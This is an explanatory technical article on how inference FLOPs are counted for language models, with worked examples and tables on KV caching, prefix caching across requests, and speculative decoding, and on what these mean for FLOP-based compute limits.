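# How inference FLOPs depend on caching, speculative decoding, quantization and distillation

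## What is being counted when a language model's computation is measured in FLOPs?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it, such as the answer to a question. Training builds the model. Inference is everything afterwards: each time somebody sends the finished model a request, chips in a data centre run its calculation again. Nearly all of that work is arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of that kind. FLOPs, the plural, is a total, and FLOP/s is a speed, in operations per second. (Many papers write FLOPS for either, and the reader has to work out which from the context.)

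The number of FLOPs needed to produce an answer depends on the model, the length of the text and the serving stack, which is the hardware, software and settings used to run the model for its users. Two companies could therefore serve the same model and return the same answer but do very different amounts of arithmetic.

### From text to arithmetic

The text is first split into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each token is then converted into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers whose length is the model's width. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vectors pass through a stack of similar layers. The Stanford textbook chapter *Transformers* gives the depth of the stack as 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer mainly multiplies the vectors by large tables of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set during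 training. One run of the whole calculation over one or more tokens is a forward pass, and the software uses its result to pick the next token.

A language model produces an answer in two phases, called prefill and decode in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas et al., 2022). In prefill, one forward pass can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is already available. In decode, each forward pass yields one new token per request, and the next pass cannot start until that token exists, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes in a row. To make better use of the chips, operators batch requests from many users into the same pass, and during decode each request contributes one token to it.

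### Two operations per weight

To multiply a vector by a matrix of weights, a chip multiplies each weight by one entry of the vector and adds the product to a running sum. Each weight therefore requires two floating-point operations (FLOPs), one multiplication and one addition. If a model uses each of its N weights this way once per token, a forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token.

Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with roughly 8 billion parameters, therefore needs about 16 billion FLOPs per token. A 2,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10¹³ FLOPs. Training takes three times as many FLOPs per token, 6N, because it also runs a backward pass through the network, which needs two multiplications of the same size for every one in the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works through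 both results matrix by matrix.

The rule holds for dense models, in which every weight is used for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, so only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active for each token. For such a model, N is the number of active parameters, so Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6 billion FLOPs per token instead of 60 billion.

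Attention adds a second term. It is the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it. In every layer the model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The chip compares the new token's query with the key of each token in the context, which takes about 2 FLOPs per unit of width, and then adds up the values in proportion to the results, which takes about 2 more. No weights are involved, so the 2N rule misses all of this. Summed over the layers, the extra cost per token is

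4 × layers × width × context length.

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the training FLOPs per token as 6N + 12 × layers × width × context length, where N is the number of parameters. The forward pass accounts for a third of this total.

Attention adds little computation when someone asks a chatbot a short question, but it matters when they give it a long report or a large body of code. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each token of context adds about half a million FLOPs to the computation for the next token. At 1,000 tokens of context, that adds 3% to the 16 billion FLOPs from the model's weights, and at 8,000 tokens it adds 26%. The two terms would be equal near 30,000 tokens. In general, How To Scale Your Model puts the crossover at a context of eight times the width, or about 64,000 tokens for a model 8,000 wide.

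Even with the formula, sources differ on what to count. Turning a token into its first vector is a table lookup. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts it as zero operations in *Estimation*, its current method. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, count it as a full matrix multiplication. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits the lookup and also the attention term, which came to about 2% of the total in that model's main training phase. These differences are small. A larger one is whether a multiply-and-add, which chips usually perform as a single instruction, counts as one operation or two. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring tools count it as one, which halves the total. Chip makers count it as two when they advertise speeds, and so does the 2N rule.

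### Three counts

Everything above concerns model FLOPs, the operations a formula assigns to a given model and token sequence, assuming each token is processed once. Hardware FLOPs are the operations the chips carried out, including repeated work, discarded work and padding. A chip-time estimate infers the number of operations from how many chips ran, for how long and how fast.

The distinction between model FLOPs and hardware FLOPs grew out of training. In 2022 the Google team behind PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, popularised model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the model FLOPs completed per second divided by the chips' theoretical peak. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) followed PaLM's definition and added hardware FLOPs utilisation, which counts all the arithmetic the chips perform. Both measures were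 needed because training uses the intermediate results of the forward pass a second time, and software can save memory by discarding them and computing them again. Recomputing everything takes one extra forward pass, or a third more arithmetic. The paper's selective method recomputed only the parts that took little compute, which added 2.7% to the FLOPs for a model of GPT-3's size. Both methods performed the same intended calculation and so had the same model FLOPs, but full recomputation used nearly 30% more hardware FLOPs than the selective method.

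The gap can be far wider at inference because of how the chip multiplies matrices. NVIDIA's H100 works in blocks of 64 rows, and each request fills only one row during decode. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, measured batches of one to eight requests and found that real tokens filled between 1.6% and 12.5% of each block, with padding in the rest. The chip's measured throughput therefore overstated the useful multiplication by a factor of 8 to 64. Hardware FLOPs, as defined above, include the multiplication of empty rows, though one can argue about whether it counts as an operation. Since the block size is fixed in the chip, operators can't remove the padding by tuning the software and can only put more tokens into each pass.

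Outsiders rarely have either number, so they fall back on chip time:

chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation.

Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its developers reported about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, which makes 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs at an assumed utilisation of 30%. That assumption is the weak point. Epoch AI takes 30 to 50% as typical of large training runs, but because utilisation varies, it prefers to count operations whenever it knows enough about the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% in steady pretraining, 18% once restarts were included, and 13.7% in a later phase with longer texts. An outsider who assumed 40% would have overestimated the model FLOPs by a factor of two to three. The estimate also depends on the number format, which affects a chip's peak speed. In one case where the developers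 had not reported the format or the type of processing unit, Epoch AI estimated that the missing information could change the result by a factor of four.

### Memory traffic and idle arithmetic units

Utilisation is even harder to guess for inference. Pope and colleagues reached an MFU of 76% when processing prompts with PaLM. Decode typically runs far below that, because in every pass the chip has to fetch each weight it uses from memory before multiplying by it.

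The H100 version that Siavashi and colleagues tested can perform 835 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.9 trillion bytes per second from memory. It breaks even at about 214 FLOPs per byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and gives rise to two FLOPs for each token in the pass, so the break-even point is about 214 tokens. With fewer tokens the pass is memory-bound: reading sets the pace, and the arithmetic units stand idle most of the time. With more it is compute-bound. For Llama-3-8B, leaving attention aside and taking both speeds at their theoretical best, the figures work out like this:

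| Tokens in one forward pass | Model FLOPs | Time for the arithmetic | Time to read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (decode, one user) | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.02 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 32 (decode, 32 users) | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 0.6 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 214 (break-even) | 3.4 × 10¹² | 4.1 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 2,000 (prefill of one prompt) | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 38 ms | 4.1 ms |

Going from one user to 32 multiplies the FLOPs by 32 and, on this simple model, adds nothing to the time.

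Large batches do not fully solve the problem, because each request needs its own store of keys and values from earlier tokens, called the KV cache, while all requests share the same weights. For a model of more than 500 billion parameters with standard attention, Pope and colleagues calculated that 512 requests of 2,048 tokens each would need a cache of 3 terabytes, three times the size of the weights. The chip would have to read the whole cache at every decoding step. *SLIM* (2026) reports a similar limit in tests of a much smaller model. At a batch size of 256, Mistral-7B used nearly all the available memory bandwidth while the arithmetic units remained well below their peak.

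"Memory-bound" describes some real systems only loosely, though. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H100s with a batch of 32 and found that decode used only 32% of the available memory bandwidth. They attributed the shortfall to delays in starting each small piece of work, slow memory responses and the overhead of moving data around the chip. The arithmetic units were also far from fully used in that setting.

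The energy used per FLOP varies widely. In the same experiment, the chips drew 90% of their rated power during prefill and 34% during decode, but lower power does not mean less energy per FLOP. In separate tests of single matrix multiplications, Adiletta and colleagues measured about one picojoule per FLOP when the work was compute-bound, and between 10 and 1,000 times as much at small batch sizes, where the energy goes into moving data. A FLOP count is therefore a poor guide to electricity use unless the batch size is also known. Hardware trends are making it a worse guide. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips (for 64-bit numbers) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing.

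Using spare arithmetic capacity during decode adds very little time, so engineers will usually accept extra FLOPs if doing so reduces the number of forward passes. Removing FLOPs without reducing memory traffic may not speed up decode at all.

### Why the count matters

Interest in limiting inference comes from the finding that more computation at the time of use can make a model more capable, although FLOPs and capability are only loosely related, even before changes to how the model is served. Reasoning models use the extra computation to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) draws on earlier studies to estimate that ten times the inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute. By this estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs and given 10,000 times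 the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 10²⁷, which is a problem for laws that classify models by training compute alone. Ord also noted that many methods of using more inference compute stopped helping beyond some level, though developers were raising that level quickly. In a controlled experiment on small models by Boizard and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.0 on open-ended mathematics after training to answer directly and 66.3 after training to reason first. The reasoning models wrote 7 to 15 times as much as direct ones of the same size, however, and at equal inference FLOPs a larger model that answered directly did about as well in most comparisons.

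A limit written in FLOPs, which some people have proposed, needs a number that belongs to the thing it limits. If the count belongs to the task, a regulator can say how much computation a piece of work takes and hold everyone to the same figure. If it belongs to the serving stack, the same limit allows one operator several times as much useful work as another. Model FLOPs seem to escape the difficulty, but only because the definition fixes the model and processes each token once, whatever the machines did. Four common techniques put that to the test:

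- Caching keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the chips need not compute them again, and prefix caching extends this to later requests that begin with exactly the same tokens.
- In speculative decoding a cheap draft model proposes several tokens and the main model, the target, checks them all in one forward pass.
- Quantization stores or multiplies the model's numbers with fewer bits.
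- Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a teacher, and so changes N itself.

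## How much computation is saved by storing and reusing intermediate results?

A language model that kept nothing between forward passes would have to process the whole conversation again for every token it produced. Serving software avoids this by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. For an answer of a thousand tokens, the cache cuts the arithmetic several hundredfold, and practically every serving stack has one. Operators can also keep the cache after the answer is finished and reuse it for later requests. The share of the prompt that this saves processing ranges from almost nothing to more than 95%.

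### Keys, values and why they keep

Attention is the only step of the forward pass in which one token affects another. In each layer, the chip multiplies a token's vector by three tables of weights to get the token's query, key and value for that layer. A key is like the label on a file, and a value is like the file's contents. In "The cat lay down because it was tired", the query for "it" might closely match the key for "cat", so attention brings in mostly the value for "cat". The result changes the token's vector, which the next layer uses to compute a new query, key and value.

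Storing keys and values works because attention in these models is causal, meaning that a token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Take the fifth token of a text. In the first layer its key and value depend on that token alone. By the second layer its vector has absorbed something from tokens one to four, so its key and value there depend on the first five tokens, and the same goes for every layer above. The sixth token never enters into it. Adding text at the end therefore leaves all the earlier keys and values exactly as they were. (In a model whose tokens could also draw on later ones, each new word would change the vectors of all the others, and there would be nothing worth keeping.)

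The cache doesn't store old queries, because the chip uses a token's query only in the pass that processes that token. Without the cache, the chip would have to recompute the keys and values of every earlier token at every step. The key in layer 20 is computed from a vector that has already gone through 19 layers, so recomputing a token's keys and values in every layer means running almost the whole model on that token again.

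### A thousand tokens in, a thousand tokens out

Suppose a user sends a 1,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. A token pass is one token going through the model once.

Without a cache, the first answer token after a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 token passes. The second takes 1,001 because the text now includes the first answer token, and the thousandth takes 1,999. The total for a 1,000-token answer is 1,499,500 token passes, which is 1,000 × 1,000 for the prompt plus 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 999 for the growing answer.

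With a cache, prefill takes 1,000 token passes and produces the first answer token. Each of the other 999 answer tokens takes one more pass, for a total of 1,999. The last answer token never goes through the model because nothing comes after it. The cache reduces the work by a factor of 750.

For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of A tokens, the two totals are

without a cache: P × A + A(A − 1)/2

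with a cache: P + A − 1

The factor depends mostly on the length of the answer:

| Prompt | Answer | Token passes without a cache | With a cache | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 104,950 | 1,099 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,499,500 | 1,999 | 750 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50,995,000 | 10,099 | 5,050 |

The last row roughly matches a reasoning model answering a short maths question. At 16 billion FLOPs per token, Llama-3-8B would need 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for the 1,000-token answer without a cache and 3.2 × 10¹³ with one. Including attention lowers the saving from a factor of 750 to about 745.

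The smaller of the two totals matches the result of the model-FLOPs formula, which is the figure people usually quote. Using the KV cache within a single request therefore reduces the hardware's computation to that figure, but not below it.

The price is memory. Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *HBF Sucks?*, give the size of the cache as

2 × tokens × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

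where the 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several smaller attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number that makes about 147,000 bytes for every token. A document of 3,774 tokens takes up 557 megabytes in this form, while its text would fit into something like 15 kilobytes.

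### Attention to the cached text

Caching avoids recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, but each new token still attends to the whole context. The attention term in the model-FLOPs formula therefore does not change.

Attending to cached tokens takes a lot of computation in a long conversation. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (Liu, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared two requests with about 8,000 new tokens each, one with nothing cached and the other with 64,000 tokens already cached. The second request needed more computation and took longer to produce its first token. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for the first request and 4.1 × 10¹⁴ for the second, nearly three times as much.

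The share of tokens that come from the cache overstates the share of FLOPs saved. A prefix cache always covers the start of a text, where each token takes fewer FLOPs to process because it has fewer earlier tokens to attend to. In the example, the cache supplies 64,000 of 72,000 tokens, or 89%. Processing all 72,000 from scratch would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and the cache saves 84% of that.

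### Reuse across requests

With prefix caching, the server keeps the cache after finishing an answer, because the next request often begins with the same text. When a user replies to a chatbot, the software sends the whole conversation back to the model with the new message at the end. Many companies also put the same instructions, called the system prompt, before everything their users type. If the keys and values for the shared beginning are still in memory, the server can load them and start prefill at the first token that differs. The cache hit rate is the share of prompt tokens whose keys and values are reused this way.

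Liu, Yu and Yang describe how serving software usually divides the cache into blocks of fixed length, typically 16 tokens, and looks for stored blocks that match the new request from its first token onward. The chip's own memory is the fastest to reach but is small, so some operators add a much larger pool in ordinary memory and on solid-state drives. When space runs out, the software usually evicts the blocks that have gone unused for longest.

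A cached prefix has to match the new prompt exactly, because of the same causal dependence that makes caching possible. Every key and value above the first layer depends on all the text before it. If someone changes token 5,001 of a 10,000-token prompt, the first 5,000 tokens are unaffected, and the server can reuse 312 full blocks (4,992 tokens). It can't reuse the keys and values after the change, even if the remaining 4,999 tokens are identical. If the first token changes, the server has to recompute the entire prompt, so an application that writes the current time at the top of each prompt would lose its cache with every request. Ray, Feamster and Jiang (2026), in *An Internet for the KV Cache*, call prefix caching brittle for this reason. The model also has to be the same, since different weights produce different keys.

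Within these rules, the reused keys and values match the ones the server would have computed, apart from tiny rounding differences between runs. With prefix caching, the hardware therefore performs fewer FLOPs than the model-FLOPs count. When a long prompt is fully cached, hardly any of its tokens go through the model.

### What coding agents reuse

The best public evidence on how far below comes from coding agents, which are programs in which a language model works on software by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a test. The agent program carries out each call and returns the result to the model. A job can take dozens of these calls, and each time the model's input begins with all the text from the previous calls.

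For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 43 developers, including themselves, who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. The logs cover 4,265 sessions with 357,161 model calls. For each call, they record the number of prompt tokens and how many of them the provider reported as coming from its cache. The figures depend on the providers' own accounting, and the developers were computer systems researchers, whose habits may not be typical.

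Over the whole collection, the prompts added up to 54.9 billion tokens, of which 52.6 billion came from the cache, a hit rate of 95.7%. The models wrote only 0.19 billion tokens in reply. The hit rate was 97.5% for calls that followed a tool's result and 84.4% for calls that followed a user's message. Tools mostly finish within seconds, while people often take longer to respond. Calls with low hit rates began to appear after pauses of more than five minutes, and after an hour almost every call missed the cache. In one session that the paper traces, the provider had to process a large part of the context again after the user did nothing for ten minutes.

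A hit rate of 95.7% leaves 4.3% of the prompt tokens to process. If the providers had kept nothing between calls, they would have had to process 1/0.043, or about 23, times as many prompt tokens. The factor is about 22 for prompt and output tokens together, because the cache does not affect output tokens.

The median call had about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, so without the cache it would process 137 times as many prompt tokens. The ratio in FLOPs need not be the same, because the new tokens come at the end of very long contexts. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, I estimate from a formula that the FLOPs ratio is about 83 with attention included. The providers do not publish their models' dimensions, so the true ratio is unknown, but it is large under any plausible assumption.

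Even with these caches, providers processed many tokens more than once. Zhu and colleagues calculated that only 430 million of the 2.27 billion processed tokens were new text from users and tools. The providers had already processed the rest, so they did 5.3 times as much prefill as they would have with a cache that kept everything. Some of the repeated processing was of the models' own answers. The token counts suggest that with Claude models and GPT-5.5, the provider usually discarded the keys and values it had computed while generating an answer, then processed the answer again as part of the next prompt, whereas with GPT-5.4 it mostly kept them. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the discarding is related to data centres running prefill and decode on separate machines, where sending the new keys and values back takes extra work.

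Most of the rest came from eviction. Zhu and colleagues calculated what would happen to the same sessions under a simple rule, by which the server keeps a session's cache for a fixed time after its last use and then deletes it:

| Time before deletion | Hit rate | Prompt tokens processed per token of new text | Memory for waiting sessions, relative to active ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 18.9 | 0.74 |
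| 5 minutes | about 94% | 7.4 | about 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 1.8 | 5.07 |

An operator who kept caches for one minute instead of one hour would process about ten times as many prompt tokens for the same users, model and text, but would need about a seventh of the memory for waiting sessions.

Other kinds of traffic offer less to reuse. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), a study of a large cloud provider, found that even a cache of unlimited size would have had hit rates of 62% and 54% on two sets of requests. At a hit rate of 54%, a run with nothing cached processes about twice as many prompt tokens as a run with the cache, far less than 23 times as many. The study also found that 4% of user requests in one set accounted for more than 90% of the hits.

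### When someone else has done the work

A KV cache that outlives a request can also be reused by other users. Thousands of AI agents may read the same manual or news article, and each now runs its own prefill. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that the publisher run the prefill once, store the keys and values, and sell others the right to load them.

Zhang tested the idea with Qwen3-4B on an Apple M1 Pro laptop chip. A run that loaded the stored keys and values produced the same 24 tokens as a run that processed the document from scratch. Prefilling a 255-token document took 0.67 seconds, while one further step with the document already in the cache took 0.078 seconds, a ratio of 8.6. For a 3,774-token document, the times were 14.71 and 0.296 seconds, a ratio of 49.7. The paper describes these time ratios as a 9- to 50-fold saving "in compute".

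These are ratios of seconds, and the ratio of FLOPs is much larger. The step with the cached document processes one token, while the prefill processes 3,774, so by the usual formula the FLOPs differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The time shrinks much less because a pass with a single token is memory-bound. A single token is an unrealistically short question, however. With a question of 50 tokens, the reader's FLOPs would fall by a factor of about 70. So "50 times cheaper" is a reasonable order of magnitude for a short question about a document of this length, but it is not a count of operations, and it would change with either length.

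The prefill still has to be computed once. By Zhang's figures, reusing it reduces total computation from the second reader onward, and with a thousand readers each one's share of the original work is negligible. Whether to include that share in a reader's FLOP count is an accounting choice.

Where the cache is stored also matters. Zhang calculates that sending the 3,774-token document's cache over the internet would cost about $0.049, more than the $0.019 of prefill it saves, and concludes that the cache should stay in the provider's data centre. Ray and colleagues reach the opposite result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, estimating that the cache for 100,000 tokens costs $0.09 to send and $0.47 to recompute. The results differ because DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses its cache to about 10,000 bytes per token, a fifteenth of what Qwen3-4B needs, and its 49 billion active parameters require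 about twelve times as many FLOPs per token. Each byte of its cache therefore saves about 10 million FLOPs of work on the weights, compared with about 50,000 for Qwen3-4B. If other developers compress their caches in the same way, sending a cache between data centres will often be cheaper than recomputing it.

### The same text in a different place

Prefix caching saves little computation when the shared text is in the middle of the prompt. This is the normal case in retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up documents relevant to a question and pastes them into the prompt. Two users' prompts may contain the same document with different documents before it. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) points out that a prefix cache may then hold several copies of one document, each reusable only after the same preceding text.

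Position-independent caching is an attempt to reuse such passages anyway. The software stores the keys and values of a document and inserts them wherever the document turns up. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *NEBULA*, built a system that does this across many machines, and first estimated how much there was to gain. They took six public sets of requests and compared the share of tokens that an exact prefix match could cover with the share that a match at any position could cover:

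| Requests | Prefix match | Match at any position |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents (doc2dial) | 2.6% | 99.7% |
| Questions about documents (QuAC) | 3.2% | 87.5% |
| Retrieval service (RAGPulse) | 31.5% | 72.0% |
| Coding agent (SWE-agent) | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| Customer-service agent (τ-bench) | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| Team of agents writing software (ChatDev) | 77.6% | 96.6% |

For the document questions, the server has seen almost the whole prompt before, but prefix caching misses nearly all of this repeated text. A single agent's context only grows at the end, so there is little left to gain in absolute terms, although about half of the tokens that miss the prefix cache are repeats. In tests on four of these workloads, Nebula recovered an average of 76.1% of the missed tokens.

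The reuse is only approximate, because the stored keys and values were computed with different text before the document, so its tokens have never attended to what now precedes them. Most methods therefore recompute some of the tokens. CacheBlend picks those whose keys and values are furthest off, and EPIC always recomputes the first few tokens of each passage. Recomputing more tokens brings the result closer to the exact one but saves less computation, so a "recovered" token does not always save all the FLOPs of processing a token. In Nebula, the amount of recomputation depends on the method the operator plugs in. Nebula's speed tests stopped after one output token, so they did not measure how the full answers would have compared.

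Position-independent caching therefore differs from the other kinds of saving. While a prefix cache gives the result of the original calculation with less work, a position-independent cache gives the result of a slightly different calculation, which may or may not be good enough depending on the use.

### Other users and the operator's memory

The same prompt sent twice to the same model may require very different amounts of arithmetic, partly depending on the sender's earlier requests. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) covers a year of traffic from a commercial platform, 6.1 billion requests in all, with cache records for the last two months. For most requests, the cache held either almost all of the prompt or almost none of it. A request can reuse earlier work if it continues a recent conversation, but not if it opens a new one. The average hit rate is therefore a poor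 guide to any single request.

The savings also depend on other users' requests. Nixon and colleagues cite earlier findings that users seldom hit each other's caches, except for shared system prompts. But their requests compete for the same servers. When the platform was quiet, its software sent each user's requests to the server that held their cache. When it was busy, the software spread them over many servers to avoid overloading any one. Several servers then held copies of the same conversation, and these copies pushed other users' text out of the caches.

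The rule for routing requests to machines can by itself double the number of prompt tokens that must be processed. *Compositional Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of agent requests. The cache hit rate was 80.6% with one prefill machine but 58.6% with three machines that took requests in turn, which left 2.1 times as many prompt tokens to process. Spreading requests across regions can have a similar effect. *KVCompass* (2026) replayed six sets of requests from two providers, with users assigned at random to North American regions in proportion to population. When the beginning of a request was already cached, that cache was in another region 10% to 78% of the time, depending on the set. Because the users' locations were simulated, this only shows that the problem could be large.

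The savings also depend on which blocks the cache deletes. Liu, Yu and Yang simulated a 24-gigabyte cache with a week of requests from a public inference service. The usual rule, which deletes whatever has gone unused for longest, saved about 53% of prefill FLOPs. A rule that also considered how many FLOPs recomputing each block would take saved 64%. An operator using the usual rule would therefore do nearly 30% more prefill arithmetic for the same requests with the same memory. That service had many very long contexts. On five other sets of requests, counting FLOPs made almost no difference.

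Operators may also recompute on purpose, because fewer FLOPs do not always mean less time or money. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) describes a system that stores keys and values on solid-state drives. For Qwen3-4B on a machine with an H100, the paper puts the break-even point at 6,203 tokens. Below that length, the chip could redo the prefill faster than the drive could deliver the stored result. A slower chip would have a lower break-even point, so an operator who buys better hardware may end up doing more arithmetic per request. Recomputing can also save money, depending on storage prices and how long the cache would sit idle. Ray and colleagues estimate that for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Amazon's cloud, storing a cache is cheaper if it will be needed again in a day, but recomputing is cheaper if it will sit idle for a month. With another cloud company's storage prices, recomputing is cheaper even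 after a day.

There is one report of prefix caching slowing a model down. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled*, tested four reasoning models with and without it, and concluded that it sped up the models with 14 billion parameters or more and slowed down the one with 7 billion. I would not put much weight on the slowdown, since the running times in the paper's appendix do not clearly show it. The test also had little to reuse, because it consisted of short exam questions with long answers, and a sample of the server's log shows a hit rate of 11.6%. If the effect is real, it must come from the overhead of managing the cache, because a cache hit cannot add to the model's arithmetic.

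An outsider who knows the model, the prompt and the answer can calculate the model FLOPs. To calculate the FLOPs the chips performed, they would also need to know what the user had sent in the last hour, how busy the servers were, and what the operator had chosen to cache. This would complicate any limit on the FLOPs of an agent's job, because whether the job stays under the limit can depend on what is already in the cache.

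## Why does speculative decoding do more arithmetic to finish sooner?

Unlike prefix caching, speculative decoding adds operations, but it produces the answer sooner. The draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the target model checks all the guesses in one forward pass. Decoding for a few users is memory-bound, so the chip can check six tokens in hardly more time than it needs to produce one. The work on wrong guesses is wasted, but when several guesses are right, the answer takes far fewer passes.

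### One round of drafting and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, set out the method, which they had first posted in 2022. One round goes like this:

1. The draft model writes g tokens, one after another. At each position the software keeps the probabilities that the draft model gave to all possible next tokens.
2. The target model runs once over the last token of the text so far and the g drafted tokens. This gives g + 1 sets of probabilities, one for each drafted position and one for the position after the draft.
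3. The software goes through the drafted tokens from left to right. Call the draft model's probability for a token q and the target model's probability p. If p is at least as large as q, the software keeps the token. If p is smaller, it keeps the token with probability p/q. At the first rejection it throws away that token and everything after it.
4. The software adds one token of the target model's own. After a rejection it draws this token from a corrected distribution, explained below. If it kept the whole draft, it draws from the target's last set of probabilities.

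Each round yields between 1 and g + 1 tokens, so the target model never runs more passes than it would in ordinary decoding, even if every drafted token is rejected.

The target model can check all the drafted tokens at once, just as it can process a prompt at once, because the text is already available. Attention is causal, so the probabilities at each position depend only on the tokens before it. If the software has kept all of those tokens, the probabilities are the same as in ordinary decoding. The probabilities after a rejected token depend on text that isn't in the answer, so the software discards them along with the matching keys and values.

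### Why the output keeps the target's probabilities

Suppose the text so far is "She drank a cup of" and only three continuations are possible. The draft model overrates "tea":

| Next token | Draft model (q) | Target model (p) | Drafted and kept | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| coffee | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

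The draft model proposes "tea" 70% of the time, and the software keeps it with probability 0.5/0.7, so it accepts "tea" in 50% of all cases and rejects it in 20%. It always keeps "coffee" and "water". After a rejection, it picks "coffee" or "water" with equal chances, because the draft model gives each of them 0.1 less probability than the target model does. The final probabilities match the target model's exactly. If the software instead drew the replacement from the target's ordinary probabilities, it would pick "tea" again after half of the rejections, raising the total for "tea" to 60%.

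In general, the probability that the draft model proposes a given token and the software keeps it is min(p, q), the smaller of p and q. Over all tokens, these probabilities add up to the acceptance rate a, so a rejection has probability 1 − a. Each token is still short of p by p − min(p, q), and these shortfalls also add up to 1 − a. The corrected distribution divides each shortfall by 1 − a, so the probability of a rejection followed by a draw of a given token equals that token's shortfall. Adding this to min(p, q) gives the token a total probability of p.

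The proof does not depend on the quality of the draft model. Leviathan and colleagues point out that it holds even if the draft model proposes tokens at random.

The guarantee concerns probabilities, so two runs with random sampling may still produce different texts, as two ordinary runs would. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the rule reduces to keeping a drafted token if it is the target model's first choice. The text then matches what the target model would produce alone, token for token, apart from rounding effects.

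### Tokens per pass and operations per token

Assume that the acceptance rate a is the same at every position, whatever happened earlier. A round always yields one token. It yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on up to the last with probability a^g. The average number of tokens per target pass is therefore

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

Ordinary decoding processes one token for every token it outputs. In a speculative round the target processes g + 1 tokens, and the draft model processes g tokens at c times the operations each. Dividing the total by the average yield gives the factor by which operations grow:

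(1 − a)(gc + g + 1) / (1 − a^(g+1)).

With an acceptance rate of 0.8, five drafted tokens per round and a draft model so small that c is close to zero, each round yields 3.69 tokens on average, while the target model processes six. Operations per generated token therefore grow by a factor of 6/3.69, or 1.63. If drafting takes no time and checking six tokens takes as long as producing one, the answer arrives 3.69 times as fast.

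Llama-3-8B on an H100 comes close to the second condition. By the simple model used earlier, the arithmetic for six tokens takes about 0.1 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 4.1. A single user would get a token every 1.1 milliseconds instead of every 4.1. This advantage disappears when there is no spare arithmetic capacity. With about 130 users, a round has nearly 800 tokens to process and takes 15 milliseconds, the same time as the 3.69 ordinary passes it replaces.

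The first five rows below are from Leviathan and colleagues, and the last applies the same formula to a long draft with a mediocre acceptance rate:

| Acceptance rate | Drafted tokens | Speed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.96× | 1.53× |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.44× | 1.23× |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.69× | 1.63× |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.71× | 1.11× |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.86× | 1.60× |
| 0.6 | 15 | 2.50× | 6.40× |

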